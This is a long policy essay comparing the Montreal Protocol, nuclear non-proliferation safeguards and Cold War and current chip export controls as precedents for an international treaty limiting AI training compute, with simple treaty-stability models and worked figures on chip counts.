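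DuPont attributed its decisions to science. On 4 March 1988 its chairman wrote to a group of senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The timing supports DuPont's account of the 1988 decision. Science explains the 1986 change less well, although the company's own scientists had by then concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer. The science probably persuaded DuPont that regulation was coming, and the substitutes gave it a reason to prefer regulation that also bound its European rivals.

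### Four members or ten

No government can force another to join a treaty, and members can withdraw. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett therefore looked for self-enforcing treaties, in which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose ten identical countries can each cut their emissions. A country that cuts pays 3.5, and all ten countries gain 1 each from its cut. A country that acts alone loses 2.5, so without a treaty no country cuts. If all ten cut, each would gain 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

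The members of a treaty decide together whether to cut, and they gain from cutting only if there are at least four of them, since each then gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop cutting and the leaver's gain falls to 0, so all four stay. A fifth country would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 4 by staying out. The treaty ends up with four members and six free riders.

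Now let the members ban trade with non-parties, and let each member's ban cost a non-party 0.5.

| Countries already in | Payoff from joining | Staying out, no ban | Staying out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

With *m* members, an outsider gets *m* − 0.5*m* by staying out and *m* + 1 − 3.5 by joining. Joining is better when *m* is greater than 5. Four members are still a stable group, because a fifth country would get 1.5 by joining and 2 by staying out. Once six have joined, each remaining country does better by joining too, until all ten are in. No country then leaves, because its payoff would drop from 6.5 to 4.5. The treaty therefore has two stable sizes, four and ten, with a tipping point at five.

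Negotiators can avoid getting stuck at four members by writing a minimum membership into the treaty. If the treaty takes effect only when six countries have joined, nobody has to pay for cuts in a group too small to grow. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret that clause as a way to get past the tipping point. They cite a study by Wagner, which found that early ratifications caused later ones because of the trade restriction.

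Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the idea in a laboratory, where groups voted on whether to link trade to contributions to a public good. In some groups one player's vote was enough to impose the link on everyone, while others needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Players attempted linkage more often under the one-vote rule but were less likely to coordinate successfully. Overall, they did better under the majority rule.

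### If the ban is not free

The example's main assumption is that the ban does not hurt members. Trade normally benefits both sides, so stopping it hurts both. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a later model of Barrett's, includes that loss. If each member also loses 0.5 for every non-party it stops trading with, the tipping point rises from five to seven. A treaty of four would be worse than none, because each member would gain 0.5 from the cuts and lose 3 in trade. Outsiders would know that its members wanted to drop the ban.

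Members may have a reason to carry out the ban on CFC trade anyway. If they cut production but still buy from outsiders, factories can move abroad and undo part of the cut, which economists call leakage. The ban prevents this, so it protects the members' cuts as well as punishing outsiders.

The example also treats all countries as identical and assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and environmental damage. In this model, threatening an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how much the countries differed.

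In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) applies the same mechanism to climate change, using tariffs instead of a ban. Members of his club adopt a common carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from non-members. In his model, a treaty without penalties can sustain only minimal cuts, while small tariffs can hold a large club together. Barrett and Dannenberg object that he assumes all countries have agreed beforehand not to retaliate, a promise that a country facing a tariff would have little reason to keep. When they allow retaliation, linking trade to climate cooperation is more likely to leave every country with a reason to stay out.

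### Patience with members, as Russia found

The trade ban applied to countries that had not joined. The treaty has a separate procedure for members that break the rules. A committee examines the case and reports to a meeting of all members, which can offer help, issue a warning or suspend the member's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade.

Russia tested this procedure in the 1990s. In 1995 it stated jointly with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine that they might not meet their obligations, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* records. Russia reported consuming 13,955 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1996, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* notes that none of this was exempt and that Russia expected to remain in breach until at least 2000.

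The other members paid Russia to stop making CFCs. The World Bank organised contributions to compensate Russian producers for closing their plants, on top of $10 million from an international environmental fund. According to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*, the head of UNEP said the closures would remove half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals. Russia was producing only about 9% of the world's CFCs, so much of that capacity was probably idle. In December 1999 Russia adopted a plan to end production and consumption, and the members were still reviewing its compliance in 2001.

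Russia announced its own violation, and its case fits the management view of compliance, which emphasizes lack of capacity. The members were lenient even about the trade ban. In 2009 Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of CFC substitutes that the treaty also restricts, to a state that had not accepted the relevant limits. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27* required no further action, because Russia had already tightened its controls.

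Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, writes that compliance was nearly perfect and the sanctions were so credible that members never had to use them. The spread of membership is good evidence that the threat of exclusion influenced governments deciding whether to join, but weaker evidence that members would have cut off a large country that joined and then refused to comply.

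### A banned gas over eastern China

Secret production was a harder test for the treaty. In 2018 American scientists reported that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, were falling more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes after 2012, although everyone was supposed to have stopped making the gas.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise to eastern China using measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They used weather data to simulate how the gas travels and worked back to where it must have come from. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from in or around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chemistry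 World (2019) puts the Chinese share at no less than 40–60% of the global rise, which leaves a large part without a known source. The scientists could not search everywhere because many regions have no station close enough to detect emissions.

Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories, as The Conversation (2019) reported. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below the 7,200 tonnes a year of 2008–2012. The treaty survived a serious violation, but detection was slow. The first public report came about five years after emissions began to rise, and scientists took another year to locate the main source. This delay was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer builds up over decades and the atmosphere recovers once emissions stop.

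### From chemicals to chips

Like CFCs, advanced chips are a traded input with few makers. Banning their sale to non-parties would, like the ozone treaty's ban, both punish outsiders and limit the harm they could do, in this case by limiting their ability to train dangerous systems.

The threat could be stronger for chips than it was for CFCs, because India and other countries could make CFCs themselves. Suppose that only three of the ten countries in the example supply chips, and that an outsider loses 1.5 for each supplier that refuses to sell. If all three are members, an outsider loses 4.5, which is more than the 2.5 it would lose by making a cut itself. Every outsider therefore joins once the treaty is in force, however few members there are.

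This result depends on whether the suppliers can replace one another. ASML has no rival, so the Netherlands alone could deny an outsider its lithography machines. But an outsider refused memory chips by Samsung and SK Hynix could still buy them from Micron if the United States stayed out. A ban also becomes less effective as outsiders develop their own suppliers. China is the country most likely to do so, and its membership is among those that matter most.

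The greatest difference is probably that CFCs had substitutes. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but a developer that gives up a larger training run may have no other way to get a more capable model. Suppose that each country in the example loses 8 by complying, instead of 3.5. Each would still gain 2 if all ten complied, but a country that stayed out while the other nine joined would gain 4.5 despite the ban. To bring it in, each member's ban would have to take away about 0.78 instead of 0.5.

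Industry would also have less reason to support limits on AI training. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the costs of replacing CFCs were spread thinly over many users, while a handful of producers could expect large profits. Limits on training would concentrate the costs on a few developers and spread the benefit over everyone. A chip designer could still profit from a treaty that required new chips with built-in means of verification, and leading developers might welcome limits that kept newcomers out. But these gains are more speculative than DuPont's, because DuPont had already identified replacements to sell.

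Governments also agreed more readily about ozone than they do about AI. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists as reasons a tangible danger, a strong scientific consensus and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries, so that some influential states would have acted alone. There is no comparable consensus on which training runs are dangerous, and a government may see a large run as a source of military strength.

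The comparison is also weak on verification. Foreign scientists could measure CFC-11 without China's permission because it drifted across borders, but a training run leaves no such trace in the air. China's government also had good reason to close the foam factories, since they were breaking Chinese law and their output gave China no military advantage, whereas a secret training run might be the government's own.

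## Nuclear safeguards: unequal membership and enforcement by the great powers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, restricts a technology that governments want for their own armed forces. Its members, unlike those of the ozone treaty, have had to deal with governments that broke the rules to gain a military advantage.

### Two classes of member

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check that its civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use.

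In return, these members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from the countries that have it, and the nuclear-weapon states must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. These members also gain from one another's restraint, since a country gives up less by renouncing the bomb if its neighbours do the same. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the membership at 191 states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. Outsiders do not always lose the benefits of membership. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell India civilian fuel and reactors.

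The disarmament promise has no deadline, and states without nuclear weapons have complained about it for decades. On 22 May 2026, the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that one important obstacle was a sentence, insisted on by the United States, saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled over one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft.

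### From a declaration to a veto

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through a system called safeguards. A state first declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the facilities that hold it.

The next step is to compare how much nuclear material a plant should have with how much it measures. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg, so if it measures only 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The cause may be measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

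Inspectors then visit to count, weigh and sample the material, and they install seals and cameras. The timing of inspections, which corresponds to the response window in the repeated game, depends on how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon. The agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month if the material is nearly ready for use and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium.

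If inspectors find a breach, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. The Board may need a second vote to report the state to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but this takes nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. Those five are the NPT's nuclear-weapon states. Enforcement therefore depends on the agreement of the countries that the treaty already favours, and each can use its veto to protect an ally.

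### Iraq: an orderly ledger and a hidden programme

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and for years inspectors found its declared material in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that the agency visited regularly.

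Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct but not that it was complete. In 1992 the agency's Board confirmed that it could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and began requiring states to submit designs as soon as they decided to build a facility. The agency also began to use intelligence from member states and to take swabs that reveal minute traces of uranium. States that accept the Additional Protocol of 1997 must also declare uranium mines, research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and must admit inspectors at 24 hours' notice or less. The protocol is voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can decline it.

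A register of AI data centres would have the same weakness that nuclear safeguards had before 1991. It would show only what happened at registered sites, and a violation might take place elsewhere.

### North Korea: discovery without a response

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. The inspectors' samples soon showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In early 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would withdraw, and in April the Board reported it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider.

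North Korea suspended its withdrawal and agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. The Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, more than thirteen years after the Board's first report.

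Detection had worked well, but no government wanted to face the consequences of acting on it. The United States considered bombing North Korea's plutonium plant in 1994, when a war would have exposed Seoul to artillery fire. Later sanctions also depended on the great powers' continued agreement, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

The treaty's exit clause is another weakness. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It can therefore acquire material and skills as a member and use them after it leaves. A compute treaty that offered chips to its members would need a way to recover or disable the chips of a state that left.

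### Iran: from the Board to the bombing

The Council acted more firmly when Iran's case first came before it. According to NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and asked in February 2006 for the case to be reported to the Council. The Council imposed sanctions that December and tightened them until 2010, with Russian and Chinese support. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the agency had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran then exceeded them.

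By June 2025, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety, according to the text of an agency report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November.

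In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring the old sanctions on Iran. The negotiators of the 2015 deal had foreseen that a permanent member of the Security Council might protect Iran, so they let a veto block sanctions relief but not the return of sanctions. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* explains that once a party to the deal reports a serious breach, sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council votes to continue the relief. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

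Russia and China denied that the procedure was valid. According to Arab News, in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, the committee that oversees the sanctions did not meet in the following year. Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* that on 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension of the committee's panel of experts, which had 11 votes in favour. The procedure prevented a veto from legally blocking the sanctions, but it could not make Russia and China help carry them out.

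The IAEA Board did not report Iran to the UN Security Council until 9 September 2026, fifteen months after its finding of non-compliance. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

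A war that began on 28 February 2026 has brought further attacks on nuclear facilities. Since June 2025 inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant. On 13 November the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This failure to verify does not prove that Iran has diverted any material. Iran was still a member in late November, though Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* notes that a senior clerical body, the Assembly of Experts, had called for a discussion of withdrawal.

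The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three main enrichment plants, something the Council could not have done. They also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site, but it cannot check.

### What an inspector learns, an attacker can use

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran has also argued that wartime inspections would provide intelligence for more strikes.

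Political scientists had described this problem before the war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because letting the other side verify compliance also lets it see more than it needs to. Arms races are expensive, so both rivals could gain by keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they rarely do so, since a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

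In their model, state B can secretly try to arm, and state A rewards B with a better settlement as long as it does not. If A relies only on its own satellites and spies, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is B's temptation to arm secretly. Each round of arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and success leaves B better off by *G* than punishment would. The left side is the most B can lose. *S* is the largest reward A can offer, and τ is the chance that A notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. As in the repeated game, δ discounts the next round.

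With invented values of 1 for *k*, 0.1 for λ, 60 for *G*, 10 for *S* and 0.9 for δ, the right side is 4.4 and the left side is 0.9 + 8.1τ, so A must notice at least 43% of attempts. If A notices only 30% through satellites and spies, it needs inspectors. But the visits that raise the figure to 43% may also show A how to win a war with few losses. A might then do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, and B, expecting this, keeps the inspectors out. In that case, no level of inspection tells A enough while keeping B safe enough to accept it.

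Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq after 1991. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and its obstruction then convinced others that it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

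A government with something to hide would give the same reason for refusing, so the theory is difficult to apply to a current dispute. In Iraq's case the evidence came later, when the invaders of 2003 found no active weapons programme. No comparable evidence is available for Iran. An American envoy pointed out that inspectors had worked in Ukraine throughout its war, but Ukraine had little reason to suspect that the agency would help Russia choose targets. Iran's suspicion is at least plausible. On 12 June 2025 it told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency still does not know the plant's exact location.

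### Three inspections or seven

Governments that accept inspection in principle may still disagree about how much uncertainty they can tolerate. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect some suspicious events on site. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, compared with the 20 that the United States proposed. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to a chronology in Time.

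In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean (1963) explained that his side wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections, while American estimates gave at most 20. Better instruments allowed Dean to suggest eight to ten in late 1962. The Soviet negotiator rejected any scientific relationship between events and inspections and offered two or three. Dean replied that three would really mean one, because the Americans would never dare to use up the last of them.

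By February 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. An article in War on the Rocks treats both figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Dean's formula supports that reading, although he presented it as science. Seismologists could estimate the number of events, but they could not determine whether a government should inspect one in five of them or one in ten. If one of 60 events was a secret test and inspectors chose at random, three inspections would find it 5% of the time and seven about 12% of the time. Either number would usually miss the test unless other evidence showed inspectors where to look. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests and banned those in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory.

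### Counting chips like uranium

Several proposals for governing compute borrow from this system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names the NPT and the IAEA among the models for a "pause button" that would block training above a threshold. Haydn Belfield has proposed a chip treaty along similar lines.

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium, because they can be counted individually, come from a few factories and don't get left behind in a plant's pipes as uranium can. An agency could also define a significant quantity of chips. An H100 has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might achieve 40% of that in training, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 29,000 of them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a million chips might escape tracing, which would be enough for more than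 thirty such runs at once if each chip matched an H100.

But how many chips count as a significant quantity depends on how long the violator is willing to wait. With 5,000 H100s, the same run would take about 580 days. Chips can also be reused for another run, unlike the uranium in a bomb.

Civilian use makes AI chips harder to safeguard than enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to 60% has so few peaceful uses that a large stock is itself a warning sign. Cloud companies normally hold large stocks of AI chips, so inspectors would have to examine the computation itself. This raises the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that monitoring can reveal more than a state can safely disclose. According to War on the Rocks, records of chip use could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise compute, which sites do military work and how a laboratory organises its training.

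The article draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison between missile silos, which outsiders can see and recognise, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a pathogen. It places large computing clusters between the two, since they are visible from outside but serve many purposes. It proposes that monitoring should separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what left the site, but says nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

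Private ownership makes secrecy a commercial matter too. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors under the nuclear treaty would take industrial secrets, and they ratified it only in 1975 and 1976, after negotiations on safeguards had limited what inspectors could see. An AI developer risks more, because its most valuable product is a file that a thief can copy.

Chips also lose value quickly. Uranium that inspectors lost track of in 2025 will still be usable in a century, while a missing chip matters less each time a faster one comes out. A compute regime could therefore recover from early gaps in its register if it controlled new production. Suppliers could also punish a country without a Security Council vote by refusing to sell it new chips, which would leave it behind within a few years. Better algorithms slow this loss of value by letting old chips train more capable models.

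### Selling second-class membership again

A treaty that let only a few states train frontier AI systems would require a larger sacrifice from the others than the NPT did. Most countries that renounced nuclear weapons had no programme to give up and could still build power stations. A country that renounced frontier training might lose income as well as military strength, and would depend on foreign companies for a technology used throughout its economy.

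The leading states could offer access to chips and models in return. This could be worth more than help with reactors, but a supplier can cut off access to a hosted model within hours, so cautious governments would want guaranteed quantities or copies they could run themselves. Copies would weaken the leaders' control. Governments would also ask when the leaders planned to restrain themselves. They could point out that the five nuclear-weapon states removed specific commitments from the conference draft in 2026, 56 years after their treaty took effect.

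Some states in the lower class would be well placed to refuse that status. The Netherlands and South Korea do not lead in frontier models, but the leading states need Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips. The two countries could insist that any threshold apply to every state from the start. A common threshold would be easier to defend than a permanent list of privileged states, although states already ahead would keep the models they had trained.

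The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. This gave the states without nuclear weapons one means of pressure, since they could make renewal depend on disarmament. They lost it in 1995, when the members made the treaty permanent. A compute treaty with a short term would give its weaker members the same leverage, but it would also give every member a date by which to prepare for a race.

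## American chip controls and the Pax Silica group

The United States decides who may buy the most advanced AI chips and, since November 2026, who may rent large numbers of them abroad. These rules are the closest governments have come to enforcement on compute, because companies that break them risk fines, prosecution and the loss of future supplies. But under Krasner's definition, a regime requires several states to share expectations. A rule that one government writes, changes and drops by itself may be only a national policy that others follow because they have to. The embargo that Western governments ran jointly during the Cold War provides a standard for judging the present controls.

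### A committee in which anyone could object

In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and later from China. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom had no treaty. Its delegates met in Paris, mostly in secret, and kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses.

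CoCom's members had to agree unanimously on what went on its lists. A company that wanted to sell a listed item applied to its own government, which could ask the other members for an exception, and a single objection blocked the sale. The United States could therefore stop a German or Japanese export, but its allies could refuse to lengthen the lists. An American law of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods. No president carried out the threat, and in 1954 the Europeans obtained much shorter lists. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno argued in 1992 that CoCom worked best when the United States asked for a narrow embargo and kept to the rules itself.

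CoCom had no inspectors, as its best-known violation showed. In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, shipped four large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines could cut quieter submarine propellers, and CoCom's rules barred their sale, so the exporters described them as a simpler model. The other members learned of the sale only after an employee of the trading company involved wrote to the committee in late 1985.

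National governments punished the companies. Japan stopped Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, and a court gave two of the company's executives suspended sentences. The US Congress thought this too mild, and in 1988 it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred federal agencies from buying from the parent company. Japan and Norway tightened their export laws. The Soviet Union kept the machines. The damage is hard to measure because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

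CoCom was a regime, but only among suppliers. Its rules restricted the members' exports but did not limit their own weapons. The Soviet Union had no say in the rules and no way to earn an exemption.

### Wassenaar has lists but no veto on sales

CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China, Israel or Taiwan. Members set lists of weapons and sensitive goods by consensus and tell one another about some of their sales and refusals. Each government decides whether to allow its own exports, and no other member can block them.

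The Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule still lets any member keep a new item off its control lists. Russia has held up many additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and several governments have responded by introducing matching national controls on advanced chipmaking and quantum computers. Wassenaar was of little use to American officials when they decided to restrict AI chips in 2022, because they would have needed Russia's consent and because Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, was not a member.

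### October 2022: the United States goes first

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. BIS acted without waiting for allies. American law also applies to many chips made abroad with American software or equipment, including nearly everything the Taiwanese company TSMC makes, so the United States could control chips from a factory in Taiwan without an agreement with Taiwan.

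The rule covered chips that exceeded one limit on computing performance and another on the speed of their connection to other chips. Nvidia soon offered versions in China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. A year later BIS replaced the connection test with one based on performance density, a chip's performance relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to make resale harder, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

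The United States could not easily control the whole supply of chipmaking machines. If American suppliers alone stopped selling to China, Chinese factories could buy from ASML in the Netherlands or from Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and the American companies would lose business to little effect. In January 2023, after months of American pressure, the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to add controls. Japan's covered 23 types of equipment and took effect in July. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered some of ASML's older machines, since the Dutch government was already withholding the company's most advanced ones from China.

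Dutch and Japanese controls also influenced the American ones. Mondaq interprets one American change of October 2023 as an attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese lists. The coordination among these three governments is the part of the present controls that most resembles CoCom, but they never published an agreement. They have no committee to judge exceptions, and any of them can relax its rules alone.

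### Three approaches in fourteen months

Chinese companies could still use American chips by renting them. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

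The Biden administration responded that month with the AI Diffusion Rule. As CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* explains, the rule put countries in three tiers. Close allies could buy unlimited chips, most other countries a limited number, and countries of concern none. A country in the middle tier could generally import about 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement on security. That offer resembled the exchange of chips for rules that a compute treaty might use. Several allies disliked the rule because it put them in the middle tier, and it never took effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

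Policy on direct sales to China also changed quickly. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weakened chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. It reversed that decision in the summer, and in December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the government received 25% of the proceeds. By the measure BIS uses, an H200 has nearly seven times the computing performance of an H20.

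The Commerce Department took a third approach in a draft it sent to other agencies in late February 2026. The draft dropped the exemption for allies and made the conditions depend on the number of chips, according to the Reuters report *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* in The Indian Express.

| Size of installation or order | Conditions under discussion |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | No licence if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer accepts software that stops them from joining a larger cluster |
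| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by American export officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American data centres, or security guarantees |

The draft included on-site inspection and a technical limit on clustering, both of which a compute treaty would need. It also linked them to investment, which has nothing to do with safety. Saif Khan, a former security official in the Biden administration, thought the draft could help against smuggling but worried that the government would use licences to bargain with allies. The department withdrew it on 13 March. An official told reporters that it had only ever been preliminary (Eastland, 2026, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*). Three days later, another part of the department launched a programme to promote AI exports. Fudan University treats the programme as a separate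 initiative, not a replacement.

### Renting comes under control

In November 2026 the government adopted a narrower rule that formally ended the tiers and extended American control to rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS filed the rule on 16 November and that it took effect three days later.

Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that it will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator that later begins renting installed chips to such customers needs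 permission for the change of use.

BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and roughly 760 H100s reach the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750.

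At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days and nearly 10²⁵, the European threshold, in a year. A Chinese company that rented just under the limit would therefore need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It could rent similar amounts at several unconnected sites, but BIS adds together data centres that share a workload. Renting below the limit is more useful for running finished models than for training a large one.

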